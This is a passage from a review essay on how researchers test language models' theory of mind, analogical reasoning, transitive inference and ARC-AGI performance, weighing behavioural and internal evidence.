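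However, the evidence that the model attributes beliefs is weaker than the evidence for the lookbacks. In the main experiments, each character either knows what is in a container or has no belief about it, so no character ever has a false belief. The same record could presumably answer the question "What did Bob put in the bottle?", which is not about beliefs. The prompt also supplied the rule connecting actions and observations to beliefs. This is the logical problem again, since a system could use a record of what each person did or saw either to attribute beliefs or to follow rules about behaviour.

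Prakash and colleagues found preliminary evidence that Llama 3 uses a similar mechanism to answer questions about false beliefs in stories like the one about Noor. But they could not repeat all their experiments with these stories, and the model stored the information in different parts of its activations. When they added a third character, object and drink to the restaurant stories, none of the three models could consistently answer questions that depended on who saw whom.

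### Separating belief from reality

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) addressed the gap more directly by giving the model a character's belief that conflicts with the facts, as in "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then has to complete a sentence about either what Anna thinks or what is true.

The researchers searched for small parts of the activations that would change the answer when copied from one run to another. One part, which they call the value slot, carried the colour. Swapping it changed answers about reality 87% to 95% as much as answers about belief, depending on the model, so the slot doesn't seem specific to belief.

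Another part, the router, selected which colour to report. For example, when the model was about to complete "The cup is" with "red", the researchers copied in the router's activations from a text about someone's belief that a different object was green. The model then answered "blue", the colour Anna believed the cup was, and not "green". The same thing happened in every case. So the router carried something like "report the belief" rather than a particular colour.

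Searching for a part that has the desired effect can turn up one that the model doesn't normally use. Steele and colleagues checked this by removing the router from ordinary runs. In OLMo 2, removing the belief router reduced correct answers about belief from 96% to zero, while removing a random part of the same size made almost no difference. The concern applies less to the "beer" result, because Prakash and colleagues also got it when they copied all the activations at the end of the prompt, without searching for a part.

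The study also shows why a probe isn't enough. In one model, a probe on the activations for a colour word classified with perfect accuracy whether the word came from the sentence about belief or the one about reality. But the value slot at that word, which controlled the answer, did not encode this difference. The model selected between belief and reality later, at the question.

Two further results suggest that the mechanism is more than a response to a single phrase. The value slot worked in much the same way whether the text stated the belief or the model had to infer it from what the character had seen. In the one model where the researchers tried it, a router trained on "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced". This matters because Kouwenhoven and colleagues showed that the word "thinks" alone can shift a model's answers.

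But the same mechanism also handles things that aren't beliefs. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), a companion paper by the same three researchers, reports a similar slot and router for paintings, memories and hypothetical situations. If a flower is red in reality but purple in a portrait, the model keeps the two colours apart much as it does with Anna's cup. The model may therefore have a general way of tracking what is true in a particular context, such as a painting or a person's beliefs. Such a system could be used to represent beliefs, but having one doesn't show that the model understands that beliefs come from experience and cause actions.

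### Whether this counts as representing a belief

Steele and colleagues take no position on whether what they found counts as belief. They mention four standards that philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein have proposed for an internal state to count as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Although the standards concern a model's own beliefs, they are also a reasonable guide to whether it represents someone else's beliefs.

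The evidence is strongest for accuracy on simple stories and for use, since changing the activations changes the answers. It is mixed for uniformity, because told and inferred beliefs share a slot in Steele and colleagues' models, but Llama 3 stored its information differently in different kinds of story. Coherence is the least certain, because GPT-4o's inferences about Jason often contradicted its predictions and nobody has looked for the cause inside that model.

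Even the evidence that the model uses its representations of belief is narrow, because the experiments only test whether it names the right drink or colour. Saxena and colleagues found that a small version of Llama 3.1 could nearly always say what a character knew but often failed to predict what she would do. A representation of belief should help the model predict actions as well as answer questions about beliefs.

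### Mechanisms unlike ours

People probably don't track beliefs by marking each character, object and drink with its order of appearance, but this difference doesn't show that the models lack the capacity. A person with a pencil, a person with an abacus and an electronic calculator can all add, though they do it in different ways. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for dismissing a model's strategy just because it differs from the human one.

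We also know too little about the human mechanism to use it as a standard. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Jamali and colleagues, who found single neurons in the human prefrontal cortex that encode information about other people's beliefs. This finding is more like a probe result than the step-by-step account that Prakash and colleagues give for Llama 3.

A difference in mechanism matters if it leads to different behaviour. The model's trouble with a third character is a better reason for doubt than the ordering marks, since most people could follow three colleagues in a restaurant. A difference in mechanism can also affect what else we should expect of the model. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, points out that reasoning may have a different place among a model's abilities than among a person's. The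 same may be true of tracking beliefs.

If "theory of mind" means a particular kind of process, then whether a model has it depends partly on how the model works. A sceptic who uses this definition has to describe the process in terms that a machine could in principle satisfy. "The way people do it" is not enough, because two people might do it differently.

### Whether internal evidence is necessary

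In *Beyond Behavior*, Konigsberg (2026) argues that behavioural evidence is indispensable but cannot by itself establish that a system reasons or understands, because those are claims about process and a benchmark score shows only that the outputs were correct. When other people tell us they are in pain, we can also rely on what we know about their bodies, childhoods and evolutionary history, but we have no such background for a machine. He compares AI evaluation to psychology before the late 1950s, when behaviourists refused to study inner processes.

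In *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) also object to judging a system only by its results. They give the example of two negotiators who win the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats. They propose observing what a system does along the way and how its behaviour changes when its environment changes. They say this complements research on a model's internals.

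The remaining disagreement is over how much behaviour can reveal about process. Cherep and colleagues support their side by citing a case in which a purely behavioural test revealed how controllers for walking robots worked. A very simple controller, which just repeats a rhythm, was competitive with controllers that had learned to walk using sensors. When researchers added noise to the sensors, the learned controllers got much worse, but the simple one kept working because it didn't use sensors.

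Konigsberg's history also supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. The psychologists who replaced behaviourism started to theorise about inner processes, but much of their evidence for these processes was still behaviour, such as reaction times and patterns of error. So behaviour can sometimes support a claim about process, though a high score on a single benchmark usually can't.

Internal evidence depends on behaviour. Prakash and colleagues could identify the mark for "first drink" only because changing it made the model say "beer", and they needed a task that the model could already do. Internal evidence is most valuable when several explanations predict the same answers on all the items that researchers can think of, or when a developer may have trained the model on those items, because researchers may then learn more from one well-chosen patch than from another thousand questions.

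### The problem of narrow results

Freiesleben doubts that research of this kind can yet show that a model has a complex ability. He notes that researchers have mainly found mechanisms for narrow concepts and tasks, such as the location Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge and addition. To support a claim about reasoning, they would need to reliably connect structures inside the model to the whole range of behaviour we associate with reasoning.

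The work on belief tracking partly answers him. Lookbacks work for many combinations of characters, objects and drinks, and they appear in models from different developers. Other methods also provide some evidence. *Mechanist* (2026) describes an AI system that ran its own study of how models separate facts from people's beliefs. The system found specific attention heads involved in this in the Pythia and OLMo models, and in Pythia the ability developed during training along with those heads.

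Keeping track of two people in a restaurant is only a small part of theory of mind. The mechanisms that seem most general, such as the slot and router, are also the least specific to belief. Nobody has traced how a model detects a lie, avoids a faux pas or decides whether to correct a teammate in Ackerman's game, and each might depend on a different mechanism.

Patching also requires access to the model's internals, which outside researchers don't have for most commercial systems. Steele and colleagues could test GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 only by their answers. The detailed evidence therefore comes from openly available models, many of them small, while much of the dispute is about the newest commercial ones. Because those models do best when they write out their reasoning first, a full account of how they succeed would have to trace information through hundreds or thousands of written words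 as well as the layers of the network.

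## Reasoning problems with altered items

Outsiders can test a commercial model on altered problems even though they usually can't inspect its internals. If the model answers by approximate retrieval, it should do worse on a version of a problem that looks unlike its training text, even when the reasoning is the same. Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, call such versions counterfactual tasks. One example is arithmetic in base 9, where columns carry at nine instead of ten, so that 47 + 35 makes 83. GPT-4 and three other models beat chance on most of the counterfactual tasks but did worse on them than on the ordinary versions. The models seem to have combined some general skill with methods that work only under the usual conditions.

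But an altered problem can also be harder for reasons unrelated to the capacity being tested. The most detailed argument about this concerns puzzles made of letters.

### Letter-string analogies

If abc changes to abd, what does pqrs become? Most people answer pqrt, because the last letter moves one step along the alphabet. The answer pqrd is defensible because it fits the rule "change the last letter to d", but people generally agree that pqrt is best. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed puzzles of this kind in 1985 as a simplified setting for studying how people make analogies.

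In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023), the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave GPT-3 and 57 students several types of analogy problem, including letter strings. GPT-3 beat the average student on most kinds of letter-string problem. The psychologists concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in the model without any training on the task. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) repeated parts of the study with an open model, Mixtral-8x7B, and confirmed the results for digit puzzles, another of the problem types.

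Approximate retrieval is a credible rival explanation for success on the letter-string puzzles, since a model's training text contains the alphabet in its usual order many times. In *Response* (2023), Hodel and West therefore gave GPT-3 puzzles based on a shuffled alphabet, beginning x y l k w b f z t n j r, which they included in the question. GPT-3 did poorly. A version of the earlier puzzle in this alphabet might be "If xyl changes to xyk, what does ztnj become?" The answer is ztnr, because r comes after j, but a solver who slips back into the ordinary alphabet will say ztnk.

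In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) varied the alphabet more systematically, moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters or replacing the letters with an invented sequence of symbols. Across all the alphabets, including the ordinary one, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well however many letters had moved. The models did worse with shuffled letters and worse still with symbols.

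Lewis and Mitchell gave people the same altered items and found that the alterations did not make the puzzles much harder for them. These people also did better on the original puzzles than the students in the 2023 study had, and generally better than the models. So whether GPT-3 matched people even on ordinary letter strings depends somewhat on which people took the test.

### The reply about counting

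Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2025) that a shuffled alphabet adds a second task. The solver has to count how far apart two letters are in an unfamiliar list, and language models count badly.

They tested GPT-4 on problems in Hodel and West's alphabet, some of which moved a letter by two places. In one of these, qahv changes to qahm. In that alphabet, m is two places after v, so kwbf should become kwbt. GPT-4 got 21.7% of the problems right, but a version that could write and run code did about as well as people. For the kwbf problem, it wrote a program to find each letter's position, identified that the last letter had gone from position 15 to position 17, and moved the last letter of kwbf by two places. The researchers had neither told it to use code nor mentioned positions.

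Several controls support their explanation. The version with code got only 22.5% right when the researchers told it not to run any, so running code was its only advantage. Without code, GPT-4 correctly named the distance between two letters only 10.8% of the time, which is worse than guessing among the possible distances of −2 to 2. Webb, Holyoak and Lu's 2024 preprint of the same article reports almost identical scores on a newly shuffled alphabet, which is evidence against contamination. It also describes ten problems in which a sequence had to skip a letter. The model failed the nine in which it didn't use code to measure the gap and solved the one in which it did.

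A control test by Lewis and Mitchell seems to support the opposite conclusion. They asked GPT-4 which letter came after a given letter in a shuffled alphabet, and it was almost always right. Their basic puzzles involved only single steps through the alphabet, so the model apparently had the information it needed to solve them.

These results are compatible because GPT-4 could take a step along the alphabet when told to, but often couldn't tell what step connected two letters. That failure may not be separate from analogy, since noticing how two things are related is arguably half of making an analogy. However, GPT-4 usually noticed the relation once it had the letters' positions in the alphabet, and a model with no grasp of analogy should have gained little from them. I think Webb and colleagues are right that working out the positions was the main obstacle in their version of the puzzle.

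The model may still have been relying on familiar patterns. The code turned an unfamiliar alphabet into ordinary numbers, and a system that retrieves approximate matches might well be able to continue a number pattern. Webb and colleagues reply that people also solve new problems by turning them into familiar ones, and that the model did this without being told to. This is a fair defence of the model and its code as a combined system. But the pass is much stronger evidence against the claim that the model can't do analogies than against the claim that it does them by retrieving number patterns.

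The counting reply also doesn't apply to every alteration. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 and people on digit matrices, which are three-by-three grids with a missing entry. If the rows are 2 3 4, 3 4 5 and 4 5 blank, the answer is 6. In the 2023 study, the blank was always in the bottom right corner. When Lewis and Mitchell put it elsewhere, GPT-4's score fell from 81% to 48%, while people scored 72% on the original puzzles and 77% on the altered ones. GPT-4 correctly located the blank in all nine positions of a simple grid, so it could probably parse the format.

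Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference to GPT-4's performance, so it wasn't just recalling particular digits. The position of the blank mattered more, perhaps because a model trained to predict the next token is better at continuing a pattern than at filling a gap in the middle. That would be a limit on how the model reasons, but a much narrower one than being unable to reason by analogy.

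Lewis and Mitchell also found that how the models compared with people depended on the difficulty of the problems. On the most complex letter strings, which combined three complications such as reversed order and repeated letters, people got only 26% right and GPT-4 about 20%. Shuffling the alphabet made little difference to either, but an alteration can't reveal much when scores are already so low.

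### Symbol-like mechanisms

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Yang, Campbell and colleagues, including Webb, describe a three-stage mechanism for abstract reasoning in which a different kind of attention head carries out each stage.

A model might be given "river lamp river", in which the third word repeats the first, followed by "stone cup" and a gap. In the early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" convert the words into variables based on how the words relate to each other, so "stone" becomes something like "first item" and "cup" becomes "second item". In the middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" continue the pattern of variables and predict "first item". In later layers, "retrieval heads" retrieve the word for that variable, "stone". This last stage resembles the lookbacks that Prakash and colleagues found in models processing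 stories about beliefs.

If this account is correct, the models can apply a rule to words they have never seen together, because the middle stage operates on variables rather than words. This is good evidence against the view that language models only retrieve similar examples.

Finding a mechanism that detects repetition doesn't settle the argument about letter strings. Lewis and Mitchell claimed only that models' analogies are less robust than people's, not that models lack abstract mechanisms. Such a mechanism may also be no help with "two places further along", which depends on an ordering. To settle the argument, researchers would need to study a model as it fails a shuffled-alphabet puzzle. Webb and colleagues' explanation would have strong support if the model represented the rule correctly but retrieved the wrong letter, while Lewis and Mitchell would have a better case if it never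 formed the rule.

### Changed numbers and irrelevant clauses

School arithmetic problems are easier to alter without changing the reasoning. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *GSM-Symbolic*, which turned 100 problems from a popular benchmark, GSM8K, into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. Most models did worse on the new versions, particularly when the numbers changed. A model that had learned the method should have scored about the same, unless the new numbers made the arithmetic harder. The drop varied a lot between models, and GPT-4o's average score hardly changed.

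Adding irrelevant information lowered scores more, by up to 65%. Even o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, lost about 17 percentage points. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

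One rival explanation is that the models had learned to use every number in the problem, which nearly always works in school exercises. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause barely helped. These examples showed the right calculation and the models still departed from it, so it is unlikely that they simply couldn't find the method.

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were copying reasoning steps from their training data. The results with irrelevant clauses support this, but a person might also assume that a teacher mentioned the small kiwis for a reason. The researchers did not give the altered problems to people, so we can't tell how much of the drop is specific to models. Ullman's altered stories about beliefs also lacked a human comparison until Strachan and colleagues tested people on similar ones.

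### *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues, also at Apple, published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave models that reason in writing puzzles that could be made longer without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with *n* disks needs at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 10 need 1,023.

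The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. They also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached that size, although they had not reached their output limit. Giving them the solution procedure didn't help much. The researchers took these results as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

Alex Lawsen replied the same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. He argued that the largest puzzles needed more text than the models could produce. When he asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote one correctly. He also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat, had no solution because there were six or more pairs and the boat held only three people. Every subject fails an unsolvable puzzle, so failing one is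 no evidence about whether a model can reason.

Output limits explain only some of the results, because the models were already failing at around 1,023 moves, a list that would have fitted easily. But a single wrong move counted as failure. A model that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time would complete 31 moves without a mistake 97% of the time, but 1,023 moves only 36% of the time. A steep fall in the score can therefore come from a small, constant error rate, with no change in how the model reasons.

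Lawsen's program is also an imperfect substitute for listing the moves, because textbooks often use the Tower of Hanoi to teach programming and a model could recall the code. A model that can write the program has access to the procedure but may not be able to carry it out, which is what listing the moves tests.

Later work separated these problems better. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reported in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks, even when allowed to solve it in stages, but could solve river crossings with over 100 pairs when tested only on solvable versions. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues prompted a small model for one move at a time and chose each move by a vote among repeated answers. This system solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20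 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Because the researchers had supplied the strategy, the result is evidence that the model could follow a rule reliably with help, but not that it could plan.

None of these studies tested the models of 2026. The old failures are weak evidence about them, because the newest models usually reason in writing and many can run code, which removes the obstacle that Webb and colleagues identified. Changed numbers alone are also unlikely to be a serious problem, since GPT-4o could already handle them in 2024. Written reasoning made a large difference in Ackerman's game and may do the same on these puzzles. But the altered items have been public for years, so models could succeed on them today because they were trained on the alterations. A fair test would need new alterations and a comparison with people.

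### Competence and performance

Millière and Rathkopf define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success "under fair testing conditions". They think researchers apply the distinction between competence and performance to models in only one direction, looking for a trick when a model succeeds but readily concluding that it lacks the ability when it fails. With people, psychologists allow for both misleading successes and misleading failures, since a student can pass by cheating or fail from nerves.

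They describe three kinds of obstacle that can hide an ability. One is an extra demand in the task. To find out whether a model knows that "every child has studied" is grammatical and "every child have studied" is not, a researcher can ask it which sentence is better or compare the probabilities it gives to the two. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found that models often do better when tested the second way. Answering a question about grammar is a separate skill from following grammar, so a model that knows the rule may still fail the first test.

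A model may also fail a problem because it does too little computation. A transformer does a fixed amount of processing for each token, and some problems need more steps than this allows. Writing out the reasoning gives the model more steps. Millière and Rathkopf ran an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. Given a sentence about lamps made from glow sticks in jars, it had to identify what was too big for the jars. With the same weights, its preferred answer changed from "jars" to "glow sticks" as the number of repetitions increased.

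The third is interference between mechanisms. Small transformers trained on a type of addition can develop a general method while still holding memorised answers that interfere with it. Their scores on new sums improve only after further training removes the memorised answers. Someone who looked only at the scores would think the ability developed later than it did.

Unequal instructions can also make a comparison unfair. In one study, people did better than models on sentences with nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave the models a few examples, they did as well as people or better.

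These cases support the charge that researchers sometimes mistake an unrelated difficulty for a missing ability. But if a model's defenders attribute every failure to such a difficulty, no result can count against the model, just as no pass could count against the sceptics who added a new rule after each experiment on chimpanzees. Anyone who calls the test conditions unfair therefore needs independent evidence that they are.

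### Telling an obstacle from a limit

Millière and Rathkopf count something as an extra demand only if it reduces performance and is conceptually separate from the target capacity. The first condition is easy to test by removing the demand, but the second can require judgement. Counting positions seems separate from analogy, whereas recognising a relation is part of it. Ignoring irrelevant facts is probably part of solving a word problem, so a model that subtracts the small kiwis has failed at something the test should measure.

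The experiment with code is a good example of how to show that a model's failures come from something other than analogy. Webb and colleagues measured the suspected obstacle by itself, removed it, and put it back by forbidding code. The help they allowed supplied the positions but left the model much of the analogy to do. If it had also supplied the rule, the recovery would have meant little. It would be better still to keep the obstacle and remove the analogy, for example by asking the model to move a given letter two places. If a model fails this as often as the full puzzle, we learn almost nothing about analogy from its failures on the puzzle.

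The cause of a failure matters little if the claim is only about reliable behaviour. Someone deciding whether to use GPT-4 without code on shuffled alphabets would have been right to rely on the low score. But the cause matters a great deal if the claim is about the process behind the behaviour, because a sound process may fail when it gets bad input.

GPT-4 solved 81% of the original matrices but 48% when the blank was moved, so the first score overstated how well it would do on similar problems. But it still solved nearly half of the altered matrices, so at least some of its success did not depend on the blank being in the usual corner.

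### Transitive inference

Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations*, recommend that AI researchers use controls from animal research. They describe chimpanzees that learned to pick the picture matching one they had just seen, and were right more than 90% of the time. Further tests showed that the chimpanzees had learned 17 separate rules about which picture to choose rather than the general rule of matching.

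Their own example is transitive inference, the ability to conclude that A is bigger than C from the facts that A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C. Researchers have tested it in species as different as rats and wasps. A review draft of the paper describes how GPT-4o did as the researchers removed possible sources of help:

| Task | Correct |
|---|---|
| Three items, A compared with C | 100% |
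| Animals listed in their real order of size | 97% |
| Random strings of characters in place of animals | 92% |
| Animals listed in the reverse of their real order | 78% |
| Order learned only from "correct" and "incorrect" | 40% |

With real animals in the right order, a model could answer from what it knows about their sizes. Random strings rule this out, and GPT-4o still got 92% right, so it was mostly using the list. With the animals reversed, the list contradicted what the model knew. Its lower score suggests that this knowledge interfered, rather than that the model was unable to make the inference.

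The researchers adapted the last task from experiments on animals. They chose seven unrelated words and gave them a hidden order. They showed GPT-4o neighbouring pairs, such as A and B or B and C, and told it whether its choice was correct. It learned each pair within three to five trials. They then tested it on new pairs such as B and F. Each of these words had been the right choice in one training pair and the wrong choice in another, so the model couldn't succeed by picking a word that had always been right. It scored 40%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

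GPT-4o understood that it had to choose a word and kept getting the training pairs right, so misunderstanding the format or forgetting the pairs does not explain its failure. The earlier tasks show that it could also make the inference when the order was explicit.

Rane and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o lacked a general ability for transitive inference. I think it may instead have treated the six pairs as unrelated facts, since to succeed it had to realise that the feedback reflected a single order, which nothing in the words suggested. Telling the model that there was a hidden order would test this. If its score rose to around 90%, the obstacle was noticing the order. If it stayed near 50%, the model failed either at the inference itself or at assembling the order from separate pairs, and asking it to write out the order before choosing would help to distinguish those two.

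## The ARC-AGI puzzles

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI-1. Researchers usually alter a test's items after models have passed it, but Chollet designed ARC so that every item should be new to the test-taker from the start. Two harder versions have followed, and AI systems have since passed tests in the series that were meant to be too hard for them.

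### Skill and intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can produce it by building their own knowledge of the task into a system, or by giving the system as much training data as it needs. A chess program may play well for either reason, and we can't infer from its strength at chess how it would cope with an unfamiliar game.

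He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. If two systems become equally good at an unfamiliar task, the more intelligent is the one that started with less relevant knowledge and needed less experience. The full definition also accounts for how wide a range of tasks the system can learn and how much they differ from what it has seen before.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all we mean by the word. The ARC-AGI test depends only on efficient learning being a sign of intelligence.

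### The puzzles

Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, every starting grid is three cells by three with one grey cell in each row, and that cell's position determines the colour of the whole row in the answer. An answer counts only if every cell is right.

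Chollet tried to make the puzzles depend only on "core knowledge" that some psychologists think people are born with, such as the ideas of an object, a small number or a simple shape. He meant this to make comparisons between people and machines fair. He wrote 1,000 puzzles, published 800 and kept 200 hidden.

The rival explanation for a high score was that the system had memorised the answers or had the necessary skill built in. The hidden set makes memorised answers unlikely, and the variety of rules makes it hard to program each one in advance. But a developer can still give a system extensive practice at grid puzzles in general. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

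An experiment by Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, shows how much practice can raise a score. They wrote a program that generates new puzzles in the style of ARC, and trained a small network called VARC on three example pairs from each of 1,600 puzzles. It got 17.6% of the test grids right. When they trained it on 24 pairs per puzzle, it got 77.4% right. The best of eight much larger reasoning models, which saw three pairs per puzzle, got 63.5%. VARC had the same design in both cases, so by Chollet's definition the higher score doesn't make it more intelligent.

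### How systems passed

Some early systems used program search. The developer writes a library of operations, such as "select the red objects" and "move them down", and the computer tries combinations until one reproduces all the example pairs. The combination may be new, but much of the skill comes from the developer's choice of operations.

In 2024 a contest offered $600,000 for a program that solved more than 85% of 100 hidden puzzles. The best entry solved about 54%. Its developers trained a language model on puzzles and many altered copies of them. They also used test-time training, in which a system adjusts its weights on a puzzle's example pairs before answering it. This is close to what Chollet meant by acquiring a skill, although some of the skill came from the earlier training.

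In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76% on another hidden set at a low-effort setting and 87.5% at a high-effort one. People had averaged 64% on a somewhat easier public set. Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough". Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* gives an estimated computing cost of nearly $5,000 per puzzle.

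The high cost doesn't by itself mean that o3 failed Chollet's standard, because his definition concerns knowledge and experience, and o3 saw no more example pairs for each test puzzle than a person would. But o3 had reportedly trained on the public ARC puzzles, which is a bigger problem. Its score of 87.5% is strong evidence that it didn't just memorise the answers, but weaker evidence that its success didn't come from long practice at puzzles of this kind.

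*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) notes that reasoning models have since come close to saturating ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has harder grid puzzles that were meant to be difficult to solve with computing power alone. The best entry in that year's contest scored 24% on the hidden set. According to *Summits and Goalposts*, an essay on when critics of AI may fairly change their tests, the leading commercial models took about a year to approach human level on ARC-AGI-2. In ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, the subject plays unfamiliar games. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% or 99.9% on it, depending on the harness.

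### Right answers by unintended rules

Mitchell's group wanted to know whether models that solve such puzzles find the rules their designers had in mind. They used ConceptARC, a set of easier puzzles introduced in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), each focused on one of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave 480 of these puzzles to o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each model had to state the rule in words as well as produce the grid. The researchers compared the results with people's answers from an earlier study.

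In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Claude stated this rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour code number, and remove the first two. This rule happens to fit all the examples, so the researchers classed it as correct but unintended. o3's rule was to remove all the smallest objects, which they classed as incorrect because it doesn't fit every example.

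When the models received the grids as text and could run code, o3 got 75.6% of the grids right, compared with 73% for people. The table shows what kind of rule accompanied the right grids:

| | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Could not be classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
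| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

Mitchell's summary is that about 70% of the models' rules were the intended ones, compared with 90% of people's. The figure for people leaves out the answers that the researchers couldn't classify, many of which were missing or unclear. If all of those answers had come from unintended or incorrect rules, people would have done no better than o3. That is unlikely, but the unclassified answers make the size of the gap uncertain. The wording of the rules also suggests a real difference, since people mentioned objects and shapes more often, while the models more often mentioned cells, rows and numbers.

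The study's figures suggest that a right grid is only weak evidence that o3 was using the intended rule. When o3 got the grid wrong, it stated the intended rule 9.4% of the time and an unintended one 52.1% of the time. Together with the table, these figures imply that o3 produced the right grid about 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule and about 55% of the time when it stated an unintended one. A right grid therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.7 in favour of the intended rule.

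More test grids for the same puzzle may not reveal that a model is using an unintended rule. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude had to find the shape at the bottom of the pile. It chose the colour with the lowest density, meaning the fewest cells for the area it spanned. This rule works on all the test grids for that puzzle, so exposing it would require a new grid in which the bottom shape is not the least dense.

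### What an unintended rule shows

A model that finds an unintended rule has still inferred a rule that fits all of the few examples it was given. Several rules usually fit, and people choose between them using shared assumptions about what matters. For example, the numbers that stand for colours are arbitrary, but a model given only numbers may have no way to detect this. An unintended rule is therefore weak evidence that a model can't form abstractions, but stronger evidence that it doesn't form the ones people would. Whether it forms the same abstractions as people matters here because Chollet presented ARC as a measure of human-like intelligence.

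The rule a model states might not be how it got its answer, but it is a reasonable guide, since Beger and colleagues found that the model's grid matched the stated rule more than 90% of the time, whether or not the grid was right. When they ran 48 of the tasks three times, though, the models stated the same kind of rule on all three runs only about 55% of the time, so a model that misses the intended rule once may find it on the next attempt.

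Mondorf and colleagues looked for abstractions inside the models. In Qwen3.5-27B, the best model they tested, puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, tended to produce similar activations, even when the puzzles looked different and had quite different rules. Activations reflected the operation more closely than the concept the puzzle was designed to test. So the model seems to have abstractions, though not mainly the ones in the benchmark's labels. As with a probe, this doesn't show that the model uses them, and the researchers did not test this by changing the activations.

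The same study used ten test grids per puzzle instead of the usual few. Qwen3.5-27B solved 63.5% of the grids overall. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%. If it had had the same independent chance of solving every grid, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of puzzles. So it probably had a dependable rule for some puzzles and a partial or unreliable one for many others, a difference that one or two test grids per puzzle would often not show.

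### Text and images

People see ARC puzzles as coloured grids, while models normally receive rows of numbers. When Beger and colleagues gave the models images instead, o3's score fell from 77.1% to 5.6%. Letting it use code to analyse the image raised this to 29.2%. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) had already reported that GPT-4V, which could process images, did substantially worse than the text-only version of GPT-4.

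The models often misread the size of the grid or put objects slightly out of place, but they found the rule more often than they produced the right answer. With code, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the image tasks. Gemini did so for 23.5%, although it got only 5.8% of the grids right. The image scores therefore understate the models' ability to find the rules, while the text scores overstate how often they find the intended ones.

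The comparison between people and models is also uneven, because nobody has given people the puzzles as arrays of numbers. If someone did, people might also start to use patterns in the numbers.

In a preliminary test, the researchers replaced each digit with a symbol such as "?" or "&", which leaves every puzzle's rule unchanged. GPT-5.2's average score fell from 79% to 65% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and from 23% to 15% on those of ARC-AGI-2. The researchers attribute the drop to training on puzzles in the usual number format. Rows of punctuation might also be harder for the model to process for unrelated reasons. Either way, most of its success on ARC-AGI-1 did not depend on the digits.

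### Other uses of the same rule

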